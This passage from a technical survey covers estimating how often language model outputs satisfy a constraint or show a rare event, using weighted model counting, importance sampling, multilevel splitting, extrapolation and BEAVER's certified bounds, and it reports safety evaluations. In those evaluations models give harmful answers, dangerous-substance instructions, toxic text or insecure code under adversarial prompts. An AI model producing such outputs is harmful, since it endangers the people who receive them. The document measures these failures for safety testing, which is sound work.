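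The limit in m helps with records that have many fields and few rules. Jain and colleagues' algorithm relies on the fact that the count for a formula equals the count without one of its clauses, minus the number of assignments that satisfy the other clauses but break that one. Without (not a or c), the example has 6 solutions. Two of them break the clause because they have a true and c false, so 6 − 2 = 4 remain. The same subtraction gives the weighted count, 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32. Applied repeatedly, the subtraction needs at most 2^m terms, or 1,024 for a record with ten rules, even if it has 200 fields.

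### Compiling the constraint into a circuit

A counter can also record its branches as a circuit of additions and multiplications, a method known as knowledge compilation. Write a for the weight of "a is true" and a′ for the weight of "a is false", and likewise for b and c. The branches of the example then give:

value = a × c × (b + b′) + a′ × b × (c + c′)

With the probabilities from the table, the value is 0.6 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32. Setting all six weights to 1 gives the plain count, 4. Fixing a field means setting the weight of the chosen value to 1 and the weight of the other to 0. With a fixed as true, the value is 0.2. One pass through the circuit computes this value for any partial assignment, in whatever order the generator fills in the fields, whereas the backward count on an automaton only handles prefixes.

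A second pass in the reverse direction gives the future validity of every possible next choice at once. The derivative of the value with respect to a is c × (b + b′) = 0.2, which is the future validity after making a true. The derivative with respect to b is a × c + a′ × (c + c′) = 0.52. Neural network training uses the same computation to find gradients.

The circuit is correct only if the factors in each product share no variables and the terms in each sum are mutually exclusive. The rule in the example is logically equivalent to "(a and c) or (not a and b) or (b and c)", but adding the weights of these three cases gives 0.12 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.42, which is too high because the third case overlaps with the other two.

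Compilation is the slow step, and for some formulas the circuit is too large to store. *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting* (2025) reports 3.82 hours for compiling 100 formulas with the program D4, an average of just over two minutes each. Each evaluation then takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. Rounding errors stay small when all weights are nonnegative, because adding and multiplying them never cancels leading digits. The clause-removal method subtracts, so it can lose most of its precision if the valid mass is tiny.

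### Cutting the solutions into cells

When compilation fails and solutions are rare, randomly sampling assignments works poorly. Hash-based counting uses a SAT solver to find solutions and random parity constraints to limit how many it has to find. To build a parity constraint, the program includes each variable independently with probability 1/2, then requires the number of true variables among those included to be even or odd, with equal probability. Each constraint keeps about half the solutions, and the program doesn't need to know what they are to build it.

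Chakraborty, Meel and colleagues (2014), in *Distribution-Aware Sampling and Weighted Model Counting for SAT*, describe the basic method for plain counts before extending it to weights:

1. Add m random parity constraints to the formula. They divide the assignments into 2^m cells, and the program keeps one.
2. Ask the SAT solver for the solutions in that cell one at a time, excluding each one found, until none remain or their number passes a threshold.
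3. If the cell is too large, use more parity constraints. Otherwise, multiply the number of solutions found by 2^m.
4. Repeat with new random constraints and take the median.

The account rule is small enough to check every outcome, since one parity constraint on three variables has only 16 possibilities. Six keep 2 of the 4 solutions and give the correct estimate of 4. Four give an estimate of 2, four give 6, one gives 0 and one gives 8. The average is exactly 4, but a single run is unreliable because the cells are small.

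Larger cells give more accurate estimates. The typical relative error of one run is at most about one divided by the square root of the expected number of solutions in the cell, regardless of the total number of solutions. If a formula has 2⁴⁰ solutions, 33 parity constraints leave about 128, and the typical error is at most about 9%. Taking the median of several runs makes large errors rare. If each run is within the tolerance 80% of the time, the median of nine runs falls outside it only 2% of the time.

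For a true weighted count W, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the estimate v satisfies

W / (1 + ε) ≤ v ≤ (1 + ε) × W with probability at least 1 − δ

The approximation schemes for automata and grammars give a similar guarantee, but they run in polynomial time. The hash-based method makes a polynomial number of calls to the SAT solver and does polynomial work between them, but a single call can take exponentially long. Meel notes that the method does run in polynomial time when the constraint is a list of alternatives, each of which fixes some of the fields.

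Parity constraints over many variables slow the solver down. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore restrict them to an independent support, a set of variables whose values determine all the others. For instance, if a record's total follows from its other fields, the parity constraints can leave out the total. Meel reports that an automatic search for small supports shortened the constraints by up to two orders of magnitude.

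When solutions have weights, the cells must have roughly equal total weight instead of roughly equal numbers of solutions. A few very heavy solutions would make the cells unequal, so the running time depends on the tilt, which is the largest solution weight divided by the smallest. In the account example, the tilt is 0.16/0.04 = 4. Chakraborty and colleagues expect small tilts in several practical settings, partly because human experts often supply the probabilities as rough figures. For larger tilts, they offer a variant that needs a solver that also accepts linear inequalities over the variables.

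The program can also use the same cells to sample solutions. It picks a random cell that is small enough, lists its solutions and draws one with probability proportional to its weight. Chakraborty and colleagues design their sampler so that each solution's probability is within a factor of 1 + ε of its share of the total weight, although the sampler may occasionally return nothing.

### What current solvers can handle

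Researchers have held a yearly Model Counting Competition since 2020, with separate tracks for plain, weighted and projected counting. The organisers' archive of solvers, *Model Counting Competition 2024* (2024), leaves the details to a later report. *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter* (Soos and Meel, 2025) reports the developers' own tests of their solver, Ganak2, on 1,600 formulas from earlier competitions. Ganak2 counted 1,121 of them (70%) within an hour each, compared with 1,032 for the best earlier solver. "Probabilistic exact" means that the count is exact except for a small chance of error, which arises because the solver identifies cached formulas by short hashes.

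The solver that wins a competition may not be the best one for a particular constraint, and Shaw et al. (2024) warn against choosing a solver by competition results. Exact counters need a formula that splits into parts or contains repeated parts, while hash-based counters need a SAT solver that can handle the parity constraints they add. A user whose first solver runs out of time should therefore try one of the other type.

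Rules about numbers, such as a delivery date that must not come before the order date, are awkward to write as clauses by hand. *CSB* (2026) counts solutions over bit-vectors, which are binary numbers of fixed length, and translates the rules into clauses automatically. In projected counting, with a limit of one hour per formula, it solved 643 of 661 formulas in exact mode and 659 in approximate mode. In plain counting, it solved nearly six times as many formulas as the previous best tool for bit-vectors.

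An hour may be acceptable for estimating the valid mass once, but not for every field of every record. A compiled circuit needs the long computation only once, whereas a hash-based counter must be rerun for each candidate value. The counter's errors also affect the choice between values. If the two weights for a in the example are each off by 10% in opposite directions, the estimated probability of setting a to true can be 0.42 instead of 0.375.

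### When the fields are not independent

The probability a language model assigns to a field depends on the fields it has already written. Suppose a valid record needs a tax number if the account is business and a date of birth if it is private. A model writes business accounts 60% of the time. It gives a tax number for 30% of business accounts and 5% of private ones, and a date of birth for 20% of business accounts and 95% of private ones. Overall, 20% of its records have a tax number and 50% have a date of birth. The model's valid mass is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.56. Treating the fields as independent, with the same overall frequencies, would give 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32.

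Weighted counting can represent dependence between fields by adding a variable for each conditional probability. This works well when each field depends on only a few others. In a language model, each field can depend on all the earlier ones, so a record with 20 yes-or-no fields has up to 2²⁰ − 1 (over a million) conditional probabilities. Each distinct context needs its own query to the model.

Hash-based counting avoids this problem in principle, because Chakraborty and colleagues' method needs only the weight of each complete assignment and accepts any rule for computing it. The program could use the language model to compute the probability of each solution it finds. The difficulty is the tilt, the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. In the skewed five-bit model from the first section, 00000 is 59,049 times as probable as 11111. With 50 such bits, the ratio would be about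 5 × 10⁴⁷.

Another approach approximates the model with independent weights near one particular output. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023) used it to train models to respect constraints. Their method builds on the semantic loss, which *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) defines as the negative logarithm of the probability that a formula holds. Training lowers this loss. To compute their version, the pseudo-semantic loss, Ahmed and his colleagues draw one output from the model and find the probability of each value of each field with all the other fields held fixed. They then treat these probabilities as independent weights, so that a compiled circuit can compute the weighted count.

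The result depends heavily on which output the program draws. If dates of birth and tax numbers in the language model above are independent once the account type is known, the true valid mass is 0.56. The approximation gives 0.78 around a private account with a date of birth and no tax number, and 0.29 around a business account with neither. Such estimates can show in which direction to adjust a model during training, but a single one measures poorly how often the model breaks the rule.

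### Scoring a model by the probability of a formula

Richardson and colleagues use weighted counting to evaluate language models in a framework called ModelLog. Each variable stands for one prediction, such as "mammal is an acceptable next word after 'A Golden Retriever is a'". A formula states how several predictions should relate, for example that a model that accepts "dog" should also accept "mammal". The score is the formula's weighted count, which is the probability that the relation holds if the predictions are independent.

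Next-word probabilities can't be used directly as weights because they sum to 1, so when many words are acceptable, each may have a very low probability. Richardson and colleagues therefore multiply the odds of each word by an estimate of how many words are plausible at that point. In one of their examples, a small model gives "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and 0.000033 after "A computer is an". They report adjusted values of 0.58 and 0.001, but applying their formula to the numbers they print gives 0.23 and 0.002.

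The discrepancy matters because Richardson and colleagues also compare each score with chance, the share of all assignments that satisfy the formula. Their consistency measure is (score − chance) / (1 − chance). The independent generator of account records would get (0.32 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.36, worse than tossing a coin for each field. For a rule that exactly one of two predictions should hold, chance is 0.5, and a model scores higher only if it gives one prediction a probability above 0.5 and the other a probability below 0.5. The "airplane" pair is above chance with 0.58 and below it with 0.23.

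Twelve open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters did badly on such rules. They beat chance on only 16% to 23% of the pairs testing whether exactly one of a statement and its negation accepts a given word. Richardson and colleagues found similar results with different cut-offs for the set of plausible words. On "if dog, then mammal" rules, larger models often did worse. In the Gemma-3 family, the share of examples above chance fell from 79.7% for the smallest model to 45.2% for the largest.

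Richardson and colleagues caution that this doesn't make larger models worse reasoners. The larger Gemma models tend to give the specific word a higher probability than the general one, which may reflect how people write, since most would call a golden retriever a dog rather than a mammal. Treating the two words as independent also affects the score. If a model gives both words an adjusted probability of 0.5, the weighted count for the rule is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is the chance level. But if the model accepted "mammal" whenever it accepted "dog", the rule would never fail.

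Richardson and colleagues defend independence as a deliberate simplification, since each prediction comes from a separate query and the formula specifies how the predictions relate. That defence doesn't apply to the fields of a single record, because the model generates each value conditioned on the earlier ones. ModelLog also can't yet compute the valid mass of a whole structured output, because it handles only single-token predictions.

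## Estimating the valid mass by sampling

Weighted counting is usually infeasible for a language model, but sampling requires only a model that produces outputs and a program that checks them. The fraction of unconstrained outputs that pass the check estimates the valid mass for any constraint. The number of samples needed depends on how rare valid outputs are, not on the length or number of possible outputs.

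### Free generation and the exact interval

Each unconstrained output is valid with probability Z, the valid mass. If k of n independent outputs are valid, k follows a binomial distribution and k/n equals Z on average. Clopper and Pearson published an exact confidence interval for a probability like Z in 1934. At 95% confidence, its lower end is the value of Z at which the probability of k or more valid outputs is 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which the probability of k or fewer is 2.5%.

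In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test scripts for a database program. Only 2 of 500 outputs followed the required grammar. The estimated valid share is therefore 0.4%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.05% to 1.44%. The common approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives −0.15% to 0.95%. That interval includes impossible negative values, and its upper limit is too low.

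Hoeffding's inequality gives an even simpler guarantee. Nie and colleagues apply it when they estimate future validity by letting the model continue a prefix several times. The bound is very loose for rare events. It allows an error of 6.1 percentage points either way with 500 draws, and 48 percentage points with eight continuations.

If no output is valid, the estimate is 0, but the true value may still be positive. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − Z)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

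Z ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − Z is close to −Z when Z is small. After 500 failures, the bound is 0.60%. The upper end of the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is about 3.7/n, because half of the 5% is for errors in the other direction.

The same reasoning gives the number of draws to plan for. In the table, the typical error is the standard error divided by Z.

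| Valid mass | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one valid output | Draws for a typical error of 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 29 | 900 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1 billion |

The last row corresponds to the bracket task on which Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B.

These formulas assume that the tester fixed n in advance. If the tester instead draws until the first valid output appears and estimates the valid mass as one divided by the number of draws, the estimate is too high on average. When the valid mass is 0.001, the average estimate is 0.0069.

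### Multiplying the probability that the mask leaves

Under masking, every finished output is valid, so counting valid outputs doesn't help estimate the valid mass. The estimate instead uses how much probability the mask removes. At each step, the program records the feasible mass, which is the total probability of the allowed tokens. It multiplies these values over the whole output, including the step that produces the end token, and averages the products over many masked outputs.

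To see that the average is unbiased, write a₁ to aₙ for the feasible masses along an output x, and w(x) for their product. Masking divides each token's probability by the feasible mass at that step, so it produces x with probability

r(x) = p(x) / (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ) = p(x) / w(x)

The expected product is therefore

Σ r(x) × w(x) = Σ p(x) = Z, summed over all valid x

The proof requires that masked sampling can reach every valid output the model can produce. A sampler that also keeps only the 50 most probable tokens would miss some of them, and the estimate would be too low. If the software cuts an output off before it is valid, that output's product counts as 0. Leaving such outputs out of the average would make the estimate too high.

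In the five-bit example under the uniform model, if the first bit is 0, the other four must also be 0. The mask leaves half the probability at each of those four steps, so the product is 1/16. If the first bit is 1, the mask removes nothing and the product is 1. Each first bit is drawn half the time under masking, so the mean is ½ × 1/16 + ½ × 1 = 17/32. The variance of one product is 0.220, compared with 0.249 for sampling without the mask and scoring each output 1 if valid and 0 if not.

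The masked estimator never has a larger variance per draw than plain checking. Every product lies between 0 and 1, so its square is at most the product. The mean square is therefore at most Z, and the variance is at most Z − Z², the variance of a plain check. Under the skewed model, which emits 0 with probability 0.9, the products are 0.656 and 1. The variance falls from 0.214 to 0.0106, so a twentieth of the draws gives the same accuracy.

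Donald Knuth published a version of this estimator in 1975 for predicting how long a program would take to search a tree of possibilities. The method follows a random path from the root to a leaf, choosing a branch at random at each step, and multiplies together the number of branches available at each step. The product is, on average, the number of leaves. In the five-bit tree, a path that starts with 0 gives 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 2 and one that starts with 1 gives 2⁵ = 32, so the mean is 17. Dividing Knuth's estimate by 32, the number of possible strings, gives the masked estimate for a uniform model.

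### When a stable average is wrong

The products are importance weights, since they correct for drawing from the masked distribution instead of the model's own. If a few weights are much larger than the rest, the average really depends on a few draws. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w², summed over the draws

The effective sample size equals n when all weights are the same and 1 when a single draw has all the weight. For the uniform five-bit model, it is about 56% of the number of draws in a long run. With plain checking, the formula gives the number of valid outputs, which averages 53% of the draws.

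A longer version of the example shows how the effective sample size can mislead. Strings now have 21 bits, and a string is valid if it is all zeros or begins with 1. The model makes the first bit 0 with probability 0.999, and each later bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The valid mass is 0.001 + 0.999 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.001, nearly all of it from strings that begin with 1.

Masking also starts with 0 in 999 of 1,000 draws. The only continuation it then allows is twenty more zeros, so the product is 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.00000095. In 61% of runs of 500 masked draws, no string begins with 1. All 500 products are then identical, so the sample variance is 0 and the effective sample size is the maximum of 500, but the estimate is about 1,050 times too low. If a single string begins with 1, the estimate rises to 0.002 and the effective sample size drops to about 1.

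Free generation would also find nothing in 61% of such runs, but the tester would then report a correct upper bound of 0.60%. The effective sample size depends only on the weights already sampled, so a high value doesn't rule out a large weight that hasn't been sampled yet. Bounds without sampling error need a different method, such as Wadhwa and colleagues' BEAVER.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

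Masking requires a rule that a program can check on a prefix, but whether an answer is harmful or finished code passes its tests may become clear only at the end. Such outputs can be rare and still matter. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

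Importance sampling estimates such probabilities by drawing from another distribution r, the proposal, in which the event is more common. Each draw x contributes p(x)/r(x) if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. By the same argument as for masking, the average is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every output that is in the event and that the model can produce.

The best proposal is the conditional target, with the model conditioned on the event instead of the constraint. Every weight would then equal the event's probability, so one draw would be enough. But sampling from this target requires future validity, and Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that computing future validity already includes the original estimation problem.

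*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) set an early benchmark for approximate methods. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be a model's top choice on random inputs, using models with one, two and four layers. The true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was limited to 65,536 model runs, while the reference values came from 4.3 billion. Two kinds of importance sampling beat two methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations, and every method except the simpler extrapolation clearly beat naive sampling. The reference values are imprecise for the rarest tokens, because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, and the exact confidence interval for a count of four spans a factor of nine.

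Wu and Hilton estimated the probability of single tokens over inputs whose tokens were drawn independently. Angell and colleagues instead fix the request and estimate how often whole answers are harmful. As their proposal, they use the same model with a vector added to its internal activations, computed from the difference between safe and unsafe examples. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they mix the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or return to the original model after the first few tokens. They report matching the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and estimating probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 draws.

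Their reference values came from 10,000 plain draws per request, and the comparison leaves out requests for which those draws found nothing. It therefore can't test the smallest estimates, such as 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4. Even ten hits in 10,000 leave an exact interval from 0.00048 to 0.0018. (Angell and colleagues print the upper end as 0.00018, evidently a slip.)

Mixing the original and altered models at every token gives only weak protection against huge weights. If the original model has a share of one half at each step, a single token can double the weight, so 100 tokens can multiply it by up to 2¹⁰⁰. Choosing the model once per output is safer. If the program draws a tenth of all outputs from the original model and the rest from the altered one, and divides p(x) by the combined probability 0.1 × p(x) + 0.9 × r(x), no weight can exceed 10.

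Yang and colleagues go further and train the proposal by changing the parameters of a copy of the model. A differentiable score makes the copy more likely to produce the event, and a penalty keeps it close to the original. The program adjusts the penalty as the effective sample size changes. The researchers tested more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. For events that depended on certain tokens appearing and had probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation used for training.

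Even an efficient estimate can be imprecise. With 128 draws per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for events below 10⁻⁷ averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. That precision may be enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion failure from a one-in-a-million one, but not to compare two similar models.

Yang and colleagues also explain that a proposal can produce many hits and still give a poor estimate if it concentrates on the kinds of failure that are easiest to find. The other kinds then appear rarely, so most runs miss them, and they carry enormous weights when they do appear. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, found a related effect when they set up Angell and colleagues' method for strongly toxic stories and then reused its samples for a wider definition of the event. The estimate was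 1.21 × 10⁻⁴, less than half the reference probability of 2.89 × 10⁻⁴.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

Multilevel splitting leaves the model's probabilities alone and divides a rare event into more common ones. It needs a score that rises as an output gets closer to the event. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, write the probability as a product:

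P(score ≥ L₃) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₃ | score ≥ L₂)

where L₁ < L₂ < L₃ are the levels, and there can be any number of them. At each level, the program discards the samples that fall short, copies the survivors and varies the copies at random. If a tenth of the samples pass each of six levels, the probability is 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 independent samples per level, the typical error would be about 23%. Six thousand plain draws would almost always find nothing. In practice the copies resemble each other, so the error is larger.

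Liu and colleagues apply splitting to prefixes. They keep a fixed number of partial outputs, equally weighted at the start, and extend them all with the unmodified model. At set points, they sort the prefixes into bins by how close each seems to the event and give every occupied bin about the same number of places. Suppose there are 100 prefixes, each with a weight of 0.01, and 2 seem close to the event. Their bin gets 50 places, which the program fills with random copies of the two, each weighted 0.02/50 = 0.0004. It fills the other 50 places by drawing at random from the remaining 98 prefixes, and each of those places has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196. The estimate is the total weight of the finished outputs in which the event occurs. Particle methods for drawing valid outputs copy and drop prefixes in a similar way.

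Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins, but the choice strongly affects its accuracy. They tested it on a small story-writing model with a prompt that led to a toxic story with probability 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each run used 14,336 samples. The table compares ways of forming the bins:

| Bins based on | Mean estimate and spread between runs | Runs that returned 0 | Efficiency compared with plain sampling |
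| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal activations, then toxicity score | (1.29 ± 2.00) × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 times |
| Toxicity score only | (1.86 ± 4.79) × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 times |
| Random assignment | (2.14 ± 7.00) × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 times |

Liu and colleagues report a relative error of 4.2% for the first row, but this is the error of the average over all runs. A single run's estimate is typically off by more than the probability being estimated. Random assignment had the highest reported effective sample size, 4,085 against about 750 for the others, although nine in ten of its runs returned 0.

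### Extrapolating from observed probabilities

Sampling methods have to find the event at least occasionally, while extrapolation can estimate its probability without finding it by assuming something about the shape of the distribution. The better of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines them in all possible pairs. It turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones and counts how many would produce the rare token. Wu and Hilton argue that such methods could work where searching is hopeless. For example, nobody can find an input with a particular cryptographic hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating the outputs as random.

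The recombination is correct only if the two parts are independent, not merely uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu find that the method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. They replace the recombination with multilevel splitting on activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. The result is still an extrapolation, because any mismatch between the fitted distribution and the real one carries over to the estimate.

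Which method did better depended on the scoring. When high and low estimates were penalized roughly equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could score better because it tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's score is infinite for an estimate of 0, so they first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice. Parulekar and Liu's score gives an estimate of 0 a large but finite penalty.

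Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from several hundred test queries to a much larger set. They measure the probability that the model's answer to each test query shows some unwanted behaviour, then fit a line to the ten highest values to forecast the highest probability in the larger set. The fit assumes that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the highest probability among those queries. If the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁵ among 1,000, that factor is 5/6, and the forecast is about 7 × 10⁻⁵ for 10,000 queries and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for 100,000.

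Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, using up to 1,000 queries to fit the forecasts and up to 90,000 to check them. The forecasts for the worst query were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, but they were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

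Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but ignores every other way of giving the same instructions. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, which would not hold for an adversary who learns from failed attempts. Jones and colleagues checked the method only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test.

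### Checks before trusting an estimate

1. Run the same code on a constraint with a known answer. For sixteen brackets nested at most three deep, a uniform choice between the two brackets should give an average close to 610/65,536.
2. Set some of the budget aside for free generation and compare the results. In the 21-bit example, 5,000 free draws contain at least one valid output 99% of the time. Even a single one gives an exact interval that starts above the false estimate of 0.00000095.
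3. Repeat the whole estimate at least ten times with different random seeds, and report every result, including zeros. Also report what share of the total comes from the largest weight.
4. For a proposal that can produce everything the model can, average p(x)/r(x) over all draws, whether or not the event occurred. The result should be close to 1. A much lower value suggests that the proposal is missing common outputs, although a value near 1 doesn't prove that it covers the event.
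5. After tuning a proposal, use fresh draws for the final estimate. Draws that helped to select the proposal can bias it.
6. Measure the checker's false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one output in 10,000 and the true event has a probability of one in a million, about 99% of the hits are false.
7. Try other wordings of the prompt. Angell and colleagues estimated a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the most harmful of 25 paraphrases, the estimate was 0.28.

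## Bounding the valid mass without sampling error

Sampling can miss a large part of the probability without the results showing it. A program that can read the model's token probabilities can avoid this risk by adding up the exact probabilities of the outputs it has found to be valid and, separately, those it has found to be invalid. The valid mass is at least the first total and at most one minus the second. BEAVER, the method of Wadhwa and colleagues, works this way.

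### Two bounds from a tree of prefixes

BEAVER builds a tree of prefixes, starting from the empty one. To expand a prefix, it calls the model once, which gives the probability of every possible next token, and adds one branch per token. The ends of the branches, called leaves, make up the frontier, and their probabilities always sum to 1. Each leaf belongs to one of three groups: satisfying (complete and accepted by the checker), violating (complete and rejected) or unresolved. The bounds are:

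lower bound = total probability of the satisfying leaves

upper bound = lower bound + total probability of the unresolved leaves

At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved leaf. If the leaf is a complete output, the checker classifies it without a model call. Otherwise, BEAVER expands it. The search stops when no unresolved leaf has probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or when the budget of model calls runs out. The bounds hold after every step because every unclassified output lies under an unresolved leaf, and the upper bound includes that leaf's full probability.

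For some rules, a checker can reject a prefix before the output ends. In the five-bit example, where a string is valid if it is 00000 or begins with 1, no string that begins with 01 can be valid. The version of BEAVER that Wadhwa and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 required such rules. The current version accepts any deterministic checker of complete outputs and uses prefix checks only as a shortcut.

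With prefix checks and a uniform model, the bounds develop as follows:

| Model calls | Prefixes rejected so far | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 01 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 6 | 01, 001 | 0 | 5/8 |
| 11 | 01, 001, 0001 | 0 | 9/16 |
| 20 | 01, 001, 0001, 00001 | 17/32 | 17/32 |

Of the 20 calls, one is for the empty prefix, four are for prefixes made only of zeros, and 15 are for prefixes that begin with 1, even though every string that begins with 1 is valid. BEAVER needs those 15 calls because it confirms validity one complete output at a time. If the checker could accept prefixes as well as reject them, five calls would be enough. Without prefix checks, BEAVER would have to expand all 31 prefixes shorter than five bits.

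The search is faster when the model concentrates its probability. Under the skewed model, which emits 0 with probability 0.9, five calls give bounds of 0.590 and 0.690. Four more calls raise the lower bound to 0.656, which is enough to certify the prompt as safe at a threshold of 0.6.

In the 21-bit example from the previous section, where masked sampling usually gave far too low an estimate, BEAVER reaches an upper bound of 0.00198 after eleven calls with prefix checks. The true value is about 0.001. But raising the lower bound noticeably would take about a million calls, because nearly all the valid mass is spread over a million equally probable strings that begin with 1.

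### Why the most probable leaf comes first

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance ε, no search that starts from the empty prefix and expands one prefix per call can finish in fewer calls than one that always expands the most probable leaf. Because a prefix is always at least as probable as anything that extends it, every search has to expand all prefixes with a probability above ε. Otherwise one of them, or a prefix of one, would remain as an unresolved leaf above the tolerance. Taking the most probable leaf first expands exactly these prefixes. The theorem counts calls without prefix checks, and adding those checks can only reduce the number.

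A search can reach the tolerance while the bounds are still far apart, because thousands of tiny unresolved leaves can together hold a quarter of the probability. The order that is best for reaching the tolerance may also be slow to narrow the bounds for a particular prompt. Suppose a model either starts with token A, with probability 0.6, and then always writes the same 30 tokens, or starts with B, with probability 0.4, and then stops. BEAVER follows the whole A branch before it looks at B. If B is a violation, a search that happened to try B first would have an upper bound of 0.6 after two calls.

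BEAVER's order reached the tolerance with fewer calls than two other selection rules in every test. Choosing leaves at random in proportion to their probability took 1.4 to 2.4 times as many calls, and favouring branches with earlier violations took 1.3 to 1.7 times as many. Neither rule changed the number of prompts certified as risky by more than two in 300.

### What BEAVER certified

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three safety tasks. In the privacy task, a response breaks the rule if it contains an email address from the published Enron email collection. In the secure-code task, the model continues a C or C++ program from just before a line that a benchmark marks as insecure, and pattern-matching rules check the result. In the toxicity task, the model finishes a sentence and the classifier Detoxify scores it. Each task has 300 prompts,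 each combining an ordinary request with adversarial instructions. A prompt is risky if the model's probability of following the rule is below 0.9, and undecided if the bounds on that probability lie on both sides of 0.9.

The baseline draws complete responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones, so its bounds are also free of sampling error. The table adds up the results of the five models, which gives 1,500 verdicts per task:

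| Task | Maximum response | Risky | Safe | Open | Open with the baseline | Model calls per prompt | Baseline's calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 | 96 | 19 | 13 times as many |
| Secure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 | 889 | 1,139 | 1.5 times as many |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 | 1,172 | 538 | 4.4 times as many |

On toxicity, BEAVER certified prompts as risky 7.6 times as often as the baseline did, but only 1.2 times as often on secure code, where 46% of the verdicts were still undecided. On privacy, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, because a few addresses hold most of the probability and sampling finds them quickly.

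The number of prompts on which a model was risky varied greatly between tasks. Qwen3-4B was risky on 54 toxicity prompts, fewer than any other model, but on 103 secure-code prompts. Gemma-3-12B was risky on 281 toxicity prompts and 117 secure-code prompts. With 32 prompts running at once on one data-centre GPU (two for the largest model), a prompt took about two minutes on secure code and toxicity and 3.5 seconds on privacy. On toxicity, the classifier, which BEAVER called on every prefix in the tree, took 73% of that time.

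The factor of 7.6 doesn't measure BEAVER's advantage over ordinary statistical estimates, because the baseline can count only the probability of the exact strings it has drawn. For this reason, the baseline certified only 52 of Gemma-3-12B's 300 prompts as risky, although the model broke the toxicity rule at least 68% of the time on average. A budget of 2,500 calls, the limit for the two longer tasks, allows at least 78 responses of 32 tokens. A prompt with a 68% violation rate would produce about 53 violations in 78 responses, and 14 are enough to put the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the valid mass entirely below 0.9. When violations are this common, BEAVER's advantage over a statistical interval is certainty about each prompt, and sampling would often give a usable answer with fewer calls.

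### From single prompts to a share of all prompts

Users write many different prompts, so a verdict on one prompt is weak evidence about the model as a whole. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore draw 300 prompts at random from a defined set and count how many BEAVER certifies as risky. That count follows a binomial distribution, so a Clopper-Pearson interval applies. They count open prompts as not risky, so the lower end of the interval is also a lower bound on the true risky share.

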